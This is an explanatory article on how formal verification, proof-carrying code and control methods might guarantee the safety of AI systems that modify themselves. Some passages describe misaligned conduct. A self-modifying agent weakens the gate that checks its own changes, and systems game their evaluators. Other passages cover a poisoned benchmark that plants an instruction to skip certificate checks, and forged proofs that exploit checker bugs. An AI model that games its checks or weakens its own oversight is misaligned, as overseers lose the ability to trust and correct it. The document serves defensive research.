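# Formal Methods and Hybrid Systems Control as Guarantees for Self-Modifying AI

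## What would it take to guarantee a system that changes itself?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own code, prompts, memory, weights or tools, or builds its own successor. Engineers can already specify exactly what a fixed program must never do and prove mathematically that it never does it. But such a proof covers only the program that was checked, and may not apply once the system changes itself. The question is whether a guarantee can extend from the checked version to all the versions that follow.

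Three engineering traditions are relevant to this question. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating precisely what software must do and proving that it does so. Hybrid systems control deals with machines that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car whose software jumps from cruising to braking. Replacing the controller of a moving machine is also a switch of this kind. Safety-critical engineering, as practised in aviation, assumes that some components will fail and designs the others to limit the harm.

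### What can change

*Self-modification* covers only lasting changes, so a reminder that an agent writes for one task and then discards does not count. The *successor* is the system that exists after the change.

Prompts and memory are the easiest parts of a system to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to its own codebase and a one-line instruction to modify any part of it. One of the agent's tasks was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. It created a memory file without being told to keep notes. In an entry about its 66th version, it wrote that accuracy had dropped to 52 percent because an earlier rewording of the prompt had made it accept nearly every paper. In a later entry, it planned a prompt that would reject borderline cases.

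The same agent rewrites its harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, this rewriting raised the median success rate over five runs from 8.4 to 26.7 percent without changing the model.

Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. Zhang and colleagues cite *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) among the systems that update their own weights using self-generated data or interaction. A reviewer can't read a change to millions of weights line by line, as they could a change to code.

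A system can also help train its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company says that no system yet designs and develops its successor with full autonomy.

The last item is the procedure that decides which changes are kept. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed, handwritten rule to choose which versions to build new ones from. In one experiment, they let the newest version rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. Every run arrived at variants of a known search strategy that balances good scores against untried options. The resulting agents averaged 0.491 on the test tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule, though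 none of these differences was statistically significant. This is only a partial case of a system editing the procedure that evaluates it, because the system could not change the scoring code.

When a system changes itself, later versions can inherit its mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that guided a hyperagent. The tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

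### The terms of a guarantee

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot drives at speed v towards a shelf at distance d, and its brakes can slow it by at least b metres per second every second. Its *specification*, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, is that it never reaches the shelf while moving.

That statement is hard to prove directly. A robot at full speed ten centimetres from the shelf satisfies it now and violates it a moment later. The engineer therefore looks for an *invariant*: a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it always holds. Here a suitable one is

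v² ≤ 2bd.

Under full braking, v² falls by at least 2b for each metre travelled, while 2bd falls by exactly 2b, so the inequality v² ≤ 2bd remains true. When d reaches zero, v must therefore be zero too, as the specification requires. The rest of the software can take any action, provided that it starts to brake before the inequality would fail.

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver b and that the shelf stays where it is. These assumptions make up the *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that the proof relies on.

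If the robot now proposes a new route planner for itself, a procedure called the *gate* accepts or rejects the proposal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a program V that takes the current agent p and the candidate q, always halts, and outputs 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. In practice V may be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts anything that is unsafe by its own specification. This adapts the paper's definition, under which V may approve q only if q is better than p. Even a gate that refuses everything is sound, so a useful gate must also accept good changes.

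Finally, every system has a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the robot, this includes the speed sensor, the processor and the program that checks the proof. Zhang and colleagues note that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment and objective. Their system also prevented the agent from editing the evaluator, the task data or the underlying model, partly to stop it from gaming the evaluation.

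### The argument by induction

Write A₀ for the first version of a system, A₁ for its successor, and so on, and S for the specification. Nearly every method for guaranteeing a self-modifying system tries to complete the same short argument:

1. A₀ satisfies S.
2. If Aₙ satisfies S and the gate accepts a change that turns Aₙ into Aₙ₊₁, then Aₙ₊₁ satisfies S.
3. Therefore every version satisfies S.

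This is mathematical induction, applied to versions of a program instead of numbers. It is appealing because one proof of step 2 covers every change, so nobody has to foresee what later versions will look like.

A gate that is merely reliable does not give the same result. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate at step n by its false acceptance rate δₙ, the probability that it accepts an unsafe change. It shows that unsafe changes accumulate if the sum of these rates over all steps grows without limit. If a gate wrongly accepts one in a thousand unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through in a thousand independent unsafe proposals is about 63 percent. The error rate therefore has to shrink as the changes go on, without the gate blocking the good changes as well.

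Repeated checking is weaker than induction for a different reason. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) follows one AI runtime through six further releases, the last of which adds gated self-improvement. At each release, its developers re-ran their invariant checkers and recorded whether the original safety invariants still held without modification. This is sensible because it can expose a broken invariant that a one-off audit would miss. But each run supports the claim for one more version and provides little evidence about the next, so repeating the checks supplies step 1 for each version without proving step 2.

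### Where it can break

The induction is logically valid, so any failure must come from its premises. S may be wrong, the world model may be false, the gate may be unsound, or a change may alter the gate.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) draws a distinction that helps to sort them, between verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validation ("Did I build the right system?"), which the paper calls "validity". It gives the form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the terms above, φ is the world model and ψ is S. Verification can succeed on real software. The paper's example is seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes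 and unsafe operations. Yet a system can be bad even when the theorem about it is true, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong thing to require.

**S is wrong.** Russell and colleagues borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner from a standard textbook. Asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again, forever. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to test ψ against. Self-modification makes the mistake worse, because the gate then approves any change that serves the faulty S. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every accepted step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

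**The world model is false.** On a wet floor, the warehouse robot's brakes may deliver only half of b, which doubles its stopping distance. Russell and colleagues see this as the main difference between verifying AI and verifying ordinary software, which runs on a fixed, known machine model. A robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. A successor can also make φ false through its own actions. If the new route planner sends the robot through the loading bay, where nobody measured the floor, the old proof is still valid but no longer applies.

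**The verifier can be unsound.** *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes a verifier saved by the SEAR system that was wrong on 91 percent of the later trial runs it passed. A verifier that inaccurate guarantees almost nothing, however often the system consults it. The review adds that rolling back an update restores only the computer's state, so any physical damage the robot has caused in the meantime remains.

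**The change alters the gate.** Only self-modifying systems can fail this way. Step 2 assumes that the same sound gate checks every proposal, but a system that can edit all of its own code can also edit the gate. A change that looks harmless may satisfy S but weaken the gate for later changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns of a slow version of this failure, in which an agent that can modify which edits it accepts maintains its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective. Tests of current behaviour would not detect this.

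One of two broad remedies is to put the gate in the trusted base, where the system cannot change it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* states the rule that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it. Pu and colleagues work through the example of a coding agent that obeys this rule at three levels. The agent first revises the prompt it uses for its tasks, then the rule that selects its training examples, and then the procedure that revises such rules. The acceptance criteria stay fixed and external at all three levels, so a system can improve itself a good deal without changing its gate. The drawback is that the system can never repair a fault in the gate or extend it to proposals that its designers did not anticipate.

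The other remedy is to strengthen S, for the same reason that the warehouse robot needed a stronger property than "has not hit the shelf yet". The property to preserve becomes "satisfies S, and submits its own changes to a sound gate". Every change to the gate then needs a proof that the new gate is sound. This completes the induction in principle, but it requires a system to prove the soundness of reasoning at least as strong as its own, and theorems of Gödel and Löb limit such proofs.

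### What a change should preserve

"Intended behaviour" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The most modest aim is to preserve a stated property. The new route planner may choose different aisles, speeds and stopping points, as long as v² ≤ 2bd holds throughout. This property constrains only a small part of what the robot does, which leaves room for improvement but guarantees nothing about the rest of its behavior. For example, a robot that parks and never moves again still satisfies the property.

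Preserving behaviour exactly is much stricter, because the successor must return the same output as its predecessor for every input. This requirement suits a change meant only to make a program faster or smaller. It is useless for a system that is supposed to get better at its task, because the system can only improve by changing some of its outputs.

Preserving goals is harder even to define. A more capable successor with the same goal should act differently, so comparing outputs is little help in checking whether the goal was preserved, and no single inequality captures what the system is for. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* calls this problem goal stability and gives the example of an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If the AI then arrives at a complete scientific understanding of human beings in which souls do not appear,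 the wording of its goal is unchanged but no longer corresponds to anything in its picture of the world. Conversely, researchers have studied conditions under which the reward function of a decision problem can change without changing the best course of action.

Nearly all existing proofs concern stated properties. Checking whether such a property is close enough to what people meant by the goal is a matter for validation.

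### Where the question came from

Concern about self-modifying AI predates the systems that now modify themselves. The January 2015 version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* lists systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession" as a distinctively long-term verification topic. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote it with input from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter that collected nearly 7000 signatures. The paper notes the obstacle from Gödel's theorem and leaves open whether it can be overcome. It also describes adaptive control and the verification of hybrid and robotic systems as highly relevant, but cautions that they too face environments the designer only partly knows.

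The companion survey repeats the passage on self-modifying systems but adds that the best way to gain confidence in large AI systems might be software engineering standards, without formal verification. Or formal verification might be better in the long run but cost too much for the teams closest to building very powerful AI when they need it.

Two years later, Richard Mallah wrote *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) as input for another conference. He judged two techniques promising for computers that act in physical space: reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach, and the mathematics of hybrid discrete and continuous dynamics. In an entry on verifying recursive self-improvement, under a separate heading, he reported some progress in getting theorem provers to model themselves. That entry is about logic and does not mention hybrid dynamics,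 although a machine that swaps its controller while moving needs both problems solved at once.

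## How can a program prove a change safe before making it?

The induction over versions needs a gate that never accepts an unsafe change. In the most direct design, every proposed change comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the gate checks the proof before anything changes. Researchers have proved properties of programs since the 1960s, and most of their methods start from a contract between a piece of code and whatever calls it.

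### Contracts

The *precondition* P of a contract is what must be true when the code starts. The *postcondition* Q is what must be true when it finishes. A *Hoare triple*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, combines them with the code c:

{P} c {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} c {Q} means that if P holds and c runs, Q holds afterwards. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for machine code that also requires c to finish. It adds a *frame condition*, which limits the registers and memory locations that c may change. Without one, a function could meet its specification by returning the right answer and still overwrite other data.

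Take a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, on a processor with 32-bit numbers. Results of 2³² (4,294,967,296) or more do not fit, so they wrap around and start again from zero. The contract is:

- P: n is between 0 and 92,681, the largest n whose sum fits.
- Q: the result is 1 + 2 + … + n.

The old version sets s and i to zero. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s. The invariant is s = 1 + 2 + … + i. It holds at the start, when both sides are zero, and each pass adds the same number to both sides. The loop stops when i = n, which gives Q.

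Suppose the system now proposes the formula n(n + 1)/2, which is much faster for large n. The two agree in ordinary algebra, but the proof fails because this processor multiplies before it divides. For n = 65,536, the product wraps around to 65,536, and halving it gives 32,768 instead of 2,147,516,416. The gate rejects the change, which would have passed tests on small numbers.

The repaired function halves whichever of n and n + 1 is even, then multiplies the result by the other. Every intermediate value now fits in 32 bits, and Q follows. The proofs about the code that calls this function relied only on P and Q, so nobody has to redo them.

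### Comparing the new version with the old

A new version may also have a different contract, as long as the new contract *refines* the old one. The new version must work on every input the old contract allowed and produce only results the old contract permitted. The precondition can become weaker and the postcondition stronger, but not the reverse. The faulty formula would satisfy a contract that stopped at n = 65,535, but that contract does not refine the original.

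Another approach is to prove how the old and new programs relate. In relational verification, a triple means that if two programs start in related states, they finish in related states. Regression verification applies this to successive versions of a program, usually to show that equal inputs still give equal outputs. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, but the new version inherits any bugs in the old.

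Mazzucato and colleagues used relational proofs on s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic that Amazon Web Services uses for encryption. Its fastest routines are hard to verify, but some have slower variants that are easier to verify. The team proved that 15 fast routines were equivalent to such variants, then used a theorem in their logic to transfer the variants' existing correctness proofs to the fast code. Some of the optimised operations had up to 38 percent higher throughput.

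Much of this work was automatic because the versions were similar. One tool stepped through both programs together where their code was identical, and another matched up the instructions where an optimiser had only reordered them. For bigger changes, the team proved each stage of optimisation equivalent to the one before and chained the proofs together.

The 15 pairs took 19,000 lines of proof, or about 1,270 per pair. The library's ordinary correctness proofs average about 1,400 lines per routine, so line counts alone do not show a large reduction in effort, although the routines differ in difficulty. Comparison should help most when the old version already has a proof and the new one keeps most of its structure. It helps little with a complete redesign, because the two programs have few matching parts.

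Comparing the new program with the old one can help even when behaviour is supposed to change. Suppose the warehouse robot's new planner never drives faster than the old one at the same distance from the shelf. If the old planner kept v² ≤ 2bd, the new one does too.

A relational proof guarantees only the properties its relation covers. Mazzucato and colleagues give the example of two programs that compare a secret key with some data. One stops at the first mismatch, so an attacker can work out the key from how long it takes, while the other always reads to the end. Both return the same answers, so a system that replaced the slower program with the faster one could prove the outputs equal and still leak the key. To prevent this, the specification must also require that memory accesses and branches do not depend on the secret.

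### Code that arrives with its proof

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If the gate had to find its own proofs, it would also need a large and complicated program to search for them. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, gave that job to the supplier of the code. Their method, *proof-carrying code*, lets an operating-system kernel run machine code from a source it does not trust:

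1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a precondition, the rules that a proof may use, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called the safety predicate. If the predicate is true, the program cannot violate the policy.
2. The supplier writes a program, computes its safety predicate and proves it.
3. The supplier sends the machine code and the proof together.
4. The host computes the safety predicate again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
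5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code without any further safety checks.

In their small example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may write to the data word only if the tag is nonzero. The program adds one to the data word when the tag is nonzero.

The host builds the safety predicate by working backwards from the last instruction. The instruction that stores the new value adds the condition that the data word is writable. The branch before it limits that condition to cases where the tag is not zero. The two instructions that load the words add the condition that both are readable. The resulting formula requires these conditions to follow from the precondition, whatever the registers and memory contain. Necula and Lee's checker, about five pages of C code, validated the proof in 1.4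 milliseconds.

The method withstands tampering. Changing the code usually changes its safety predicate, so the old proof no longer matches. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe under the policy. This means the host does not need to know who wrote the program or why, so the method suits a gate that receives proposals from an AI system.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking their proofs took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times faster than filters for the standard interpreter, which checks every memory access as it happens. After 1,200 packets, about a second of traffic on the network they measured, one filter had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

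These filters were easy cases because they contained no loops, for which the supplier would also have to provide invariants, and because the policy covered memory access and termination but not whether a filter chose the right packets. Necula and Lee regarded the difficulty of generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. AI-written proofs may now reduce that difficulty.

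### The check inside the Linux kernel

Linux has a widely used relative of this method called eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel for tasks such as monitoring network traffic. In the standard version, the eBPF verifier analyses each program when it is loaded, so the supplier doesn't have to provide a proof. The verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and terminates. To check this, it follows every path through the program and tracks a range of possible values for each register.

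*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) shows how a verifier can reject a safe program when it tracks the range of each value separately. The program writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. If the first block has length u, the second starts at position u and may be at most 800 − u bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800, but not that they add up to 800. It therefore adds the two maximums, gets a possible end point of 1,600, and rejects the program.

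The verifier can also accept unsafe programs, and *BeePL* (2025) cites research and recorded vulnerabilities in which it did. When Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) tried to prove parts of the verifier correct, they found that some of its operations were unsound on their own but a later step corrected their results.

In a proposed change to Linux, Sun (2025), in *bpf*, keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only where it gets stuck. Suppose it cannot establish a safety condition C on a path that the program takes only when P holds. It then builds the formula

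P ∧ ¬C,

which is true if the program takes that path and the condition fails. An outside solver tries to prove that no input makes this formula true. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel does not have to trust them because it checks the proof itself. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected.

The kernel's safety still depends on the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. Sun's tests found no memory errors in it. When Cai and colleagues later tried to describe the checker formally, they found 13 bugs. Some proof steps accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it, and some arithmetic rules were wrong. The team showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

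They wrote their replacement checker, Keel, as a mathematical function and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. They then proved that a C version refines this function, never misuses memory and runs in time proportional to input size. Keel rejects the forged proofs and runs 1.3 times faster than the original. Its trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that builds the formula. If that part builds the wrong formula, Keel may accept a valid proof that doesn't establish what the verifier needed to show.

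### Code that rewrites itself in memory

The methods above assume that a program stays the same while it runs. Suppose the instruction at address 100 adds 1 to a register, but an earlier instruction overwrites it with one that adds 2. A proof based on the original text wrongly concludes that the register rises by 1. Automatic analysis has a similar problem because it usually works from a control-flow graph, a map of which instructions can follow which. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* notes that no such graph is available for self-modifying programs.

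*Certified Self-Modifying Code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) drops the assumption that a program's code stays fixed. According to *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), it treats code as an ordinary data structure. A claim such as "address 100 contains the instruction *add 2*" is then a statement about memory like any other. It can appear in a precondition or an invariant, and an instruction that overwrites address 100 can make it false.

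To keep such proofs manageable, they use separation logic. In this logic, P ∗ R means that P and R describe separate parts of memory. Its frame rule is:

if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}.

A proof about c therefore needs to mention only the memory that c uses. If R describes another routine's code, the rule guarantees that this code is intact after c runs. If c rewrites that routine, P and Q must describe the routine's code instead.

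Real processors keep copies of instructions in a cache, so after a program writes a new instruction to memory, the processor may still execute the old copy. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) includes this in the world model by describing memory and the instruction cache separately. In this model, code is data that is safe to execute because memory and the cache agree.

Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. In one version, the generated code can call the compiler, which may then alter the code that called it. The proof relies on an invariant that links the original program to the machine and stays the same when the generated code changes. The invariant requires, among other things, that the compiler is in memory and has an accurate record of which instructions it has translated and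 where it put them.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) makes the proof easier by restricting the changes. It presents an engine for a subset of JavaScript that writes each new piece of machine code into fresh memory, makes that memory executable, and never writes to it again. One theorem establishes that the engine never crashes, whatever program it runs and whatever code it generates. The proof covers code that does not exist yet because it is about the compiler that will generate that code. This resembles step 2 of the induction, except that the compiler never changes. The theorem also does not establish that the engine computes the right answers.

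### Replacing code that is still running

A correct new version can still fail if the system installs it at the wrong moment. Suppose two versions of the adding function satisfy the same contract, but the old one counts up from 1 and the new one counts down from n. With n = 10, the old version reaches i = 3 with a running total of 6. If the system switches at that point and keeps both values, the new version adds 3, 2 and 1 and returns 12 instead of 55. Each version is correct when run from start to finish, but the old version's state at the switch does not satisfy the new version's invariant.

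The simplest solution is to wait until the function has returned. This does not work for a function that never returns, such as the main loop of a controller. The alternative is to translate the state so that it satisfies the new invariant. Here, the program could set i back to 10 and the total to zero, though it would then repeat some work.

Ebner's engine uses versions of both solutions. When it discards a function's machine code, it leaves the code in memory so that any earlier calls still using it can finish. It can also move a long-running loop from the interpreter into newly compiled code, but only at certain points, where the new code either assumes nothing about the variables' types or checks them before continuing.

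The warehouse robot can have the same problem while it is moving. Suppose its successor will carry heavier loads, so the successor's proof assumes brakes half as strong and requires v² ≤ bd. When the switch is due, the robot may satisfy the old inequality, v² ≤ 2bd, but not the new one. The gate must then delay the switch until the robot has slowed down, even though the successor's proof is valid.

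### The Gödel machine

The proofs so far show that a change is safe or leaves the program's results as they were. They do not show that it is worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with some ordinary program for its task and adds three things:

- **Axioms.** These describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
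- **A proof searcher.** This systematically runs small programs that generate proofs, looking for a proof that some rewrite would be useful.
- **A switching rule.** The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has found such a proof.

In simplified notation, with U for expected utility, the machine has to prove

U(switch to the new code now) > U(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, which is the basis of the global optimality theorem. Schmidhuber explains in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that the machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because before making a rewrite it must prove that waiting for an alternative would not be better.

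The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a switch is the best choice only according to the axioms and the utility function, either of which may be wrong. The machine may also never find a useful rewrite.

The machine may also rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. In *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that the optimality claim covers even rewrites that destroy the searcher. The proof requirement therefore remains only as long as the machine cannot prove that removing it would increase utility.

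The main difficulty is finding the proofs. A learning system might propose to lower its learning rate, which makes each adjustment to its weights smaller. The change may improve accuracy in a test, but the Gödel machine would need to prove that it increases expected utility over the machine's whole future. That proof requires axioms describing how the network will learn from data it has not seen, and nobody has a precise enough description for a large network. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, identify the lack of such a model and proof as the practical obstacle. The axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof.

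Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. This does not rule out proofs for particular modifications, so the lack of a good model probably matters more in practice. They also report that today's self-improving systems have dropped the proof requirement and rely on benchmarks or statistical estimates.

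However, a gate can apply different standards to safety and usefulness. It could require a proof that the robot's new planner maintains v² ≤ 2bd, and use ordinary tests to judge whether the planner saves time. If the tests are misleading, the robot may become slower, but it will still stop before the shelf as long as the world model is accurate.

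## Can proofs written by AI be cheap and still be trusted?

A gate that requires a proof for every change is useful only if somebody can supply the proofs. For decades, writing such proofs took experts years. Designing and writing seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about two person-years, and proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20, its developers reported in 2009. Nearly half of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, but even the remaining work would take too long for a system that changes itself every week.

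AI has sharply reduced the time it takes to write computer-checked proofs. Most of the recent work uses Lean or Rocq, which are *proof assistants*. A person or a program writes a proof in the assistant's language, and a small proof checker, called the kernel, verifies every step. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check in the compiler of a blockchain language. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem.

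For a self-modifying system, the effort of updating a proof matters more than the effort of writing the first one. Ordinary software provides some evidence here too. Amazon releases a new version of Cedar, its language for access rules, only if the Lean model of it, the proofs and the tests are all up to date. The tests compare the model with the production code on about 100 million random inputs a night. A self-modifying system needs this kind of release check, though the Cedar team uses it on changes made by the team, not by the software itself.

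### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried cheap proof on software that wasn't designed to be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

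A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It calls the library at some entry point, passes it an input, and fails if the program crashes. The team automatically converted such tests into formal statements about every input. Testing every input is impractical even when inputs are tiny. There are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a billion per second would need 38 million years to try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that, for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

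The technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions ran to about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No team could review that much text, so confidence in the proofs has to come from the checker.

The proofs are about the compiled program because a proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler is correct. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) gives the same reason for a similar project, and adds that working on compiled programs lets one method cover many compilers and programming languages.

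The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Attempting a proof often exposes bugs. If Claude cannot show that a memory access stays within bounds, for example, the case that blocks the proof may be an input that breaks the program.

The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors and run differently compiled code. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and malfunctioning hardware among the risks that the proofs leave out. The property is also weak enough that an XML reader returning an empty document for every file would pass, because it would never crash.

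In two further experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. Since that description could be wrong, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

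### A compression library proved correct

Another AI project proved what a program computes. A general-purpose AI converted the zlib library from C to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the new version correct. A main theorem about the result, called lean-zip, is that for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an independent test. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to break it. In over 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could claim to contain an absurd amount of data,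 and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

The proved part had no bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs work. The runtime bug matters more for self-modification because it was in the trusted base, and every later version of a system would inherit it.

### Why the author doesn't matter in principle

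If a stranger tells you that 4,294,967,297 is not prime and offers 641 and 6,700,417 as its factors, you can check the claim by multiplying them. The check works even if the stranger is dishonest or found the factors by luck.

Formal proofs work the same way, which is why Necula and Lee's host could run code from unknown suppliers. A careless or dishonest author may fail to produce a proof, but can't make a sound checker accept a false statement. Even when an AI system writes proofs about its own successor, the gate's reliability depends only on the checker and the statement being proved.

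### What happened to the checkers in 2026

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Any such bug is serious, because everything follows from a contradiction. An author who can prove that 0 = 1 can also prove that the robot's new planner maintains v² ≤ 2bd.

Lean's kernel had several of these bugs in 2026, and AI helped to find some of them. The first came to light in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found it with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a worse bug, found by Ramana Kumar, which also got past the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. In August, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed three more, one of which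 affected that procedure too. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that release 4.34.0 fixed another three, which OpenAI had found by having AI attack the checker. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two separate ways.

These bugs had visible effects. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, recounts how Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Rocq, which checked the proofs for the 123 libraries, has also had soundness bugs over the years, and its developers keep a public list of those found.

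The polemic is partly right that checkers only move the problem of trust from the proof to another complicated piece of software, but the move is still worth making. A kernel is far smaller than 180 million lines of proof, many people can examine it, and each repair benefits every proof it checks. Stored proofs can also be rechecked with the corrected kernel.

### How to check a checker

Lean can accept a false proof even if its kernel has no bugs. It has a placeholder that tells it to assume a result for the time being, so that people can work on one part of a proof before another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs because they depended on this placeholder, although all of them had compiled. An *axiom audit* catches this by listing everything that a proof assumes. It can also catch proofs that settle a claim by running compiled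 code. Such proofs add Lean's entire compiler to the trusted base, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions.

The audit is unreliable if it runs alongside code supplied with the proof, because that code may interfere with it. It is safer to export the proof as plain data and check it in a fresh process. Lean's tool for untrusted proofs, *comparator*, compares the exported theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and allows only a short list of axioms. This procedure blocked the bug fixed in 4.32.1 but not Kumar's, because the faulty step in Kumar's survived the export and the kernel wrongly accepted it again.

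An independent kernel can catch such a mistake. Nanoda, a Lean proof checker written in another programming language, did not have Kumar's bug. But it had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Each additional kernel makes forgery harder but not impossible, because the forger needs a flaw in every kernel and one proof that exploits them all. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

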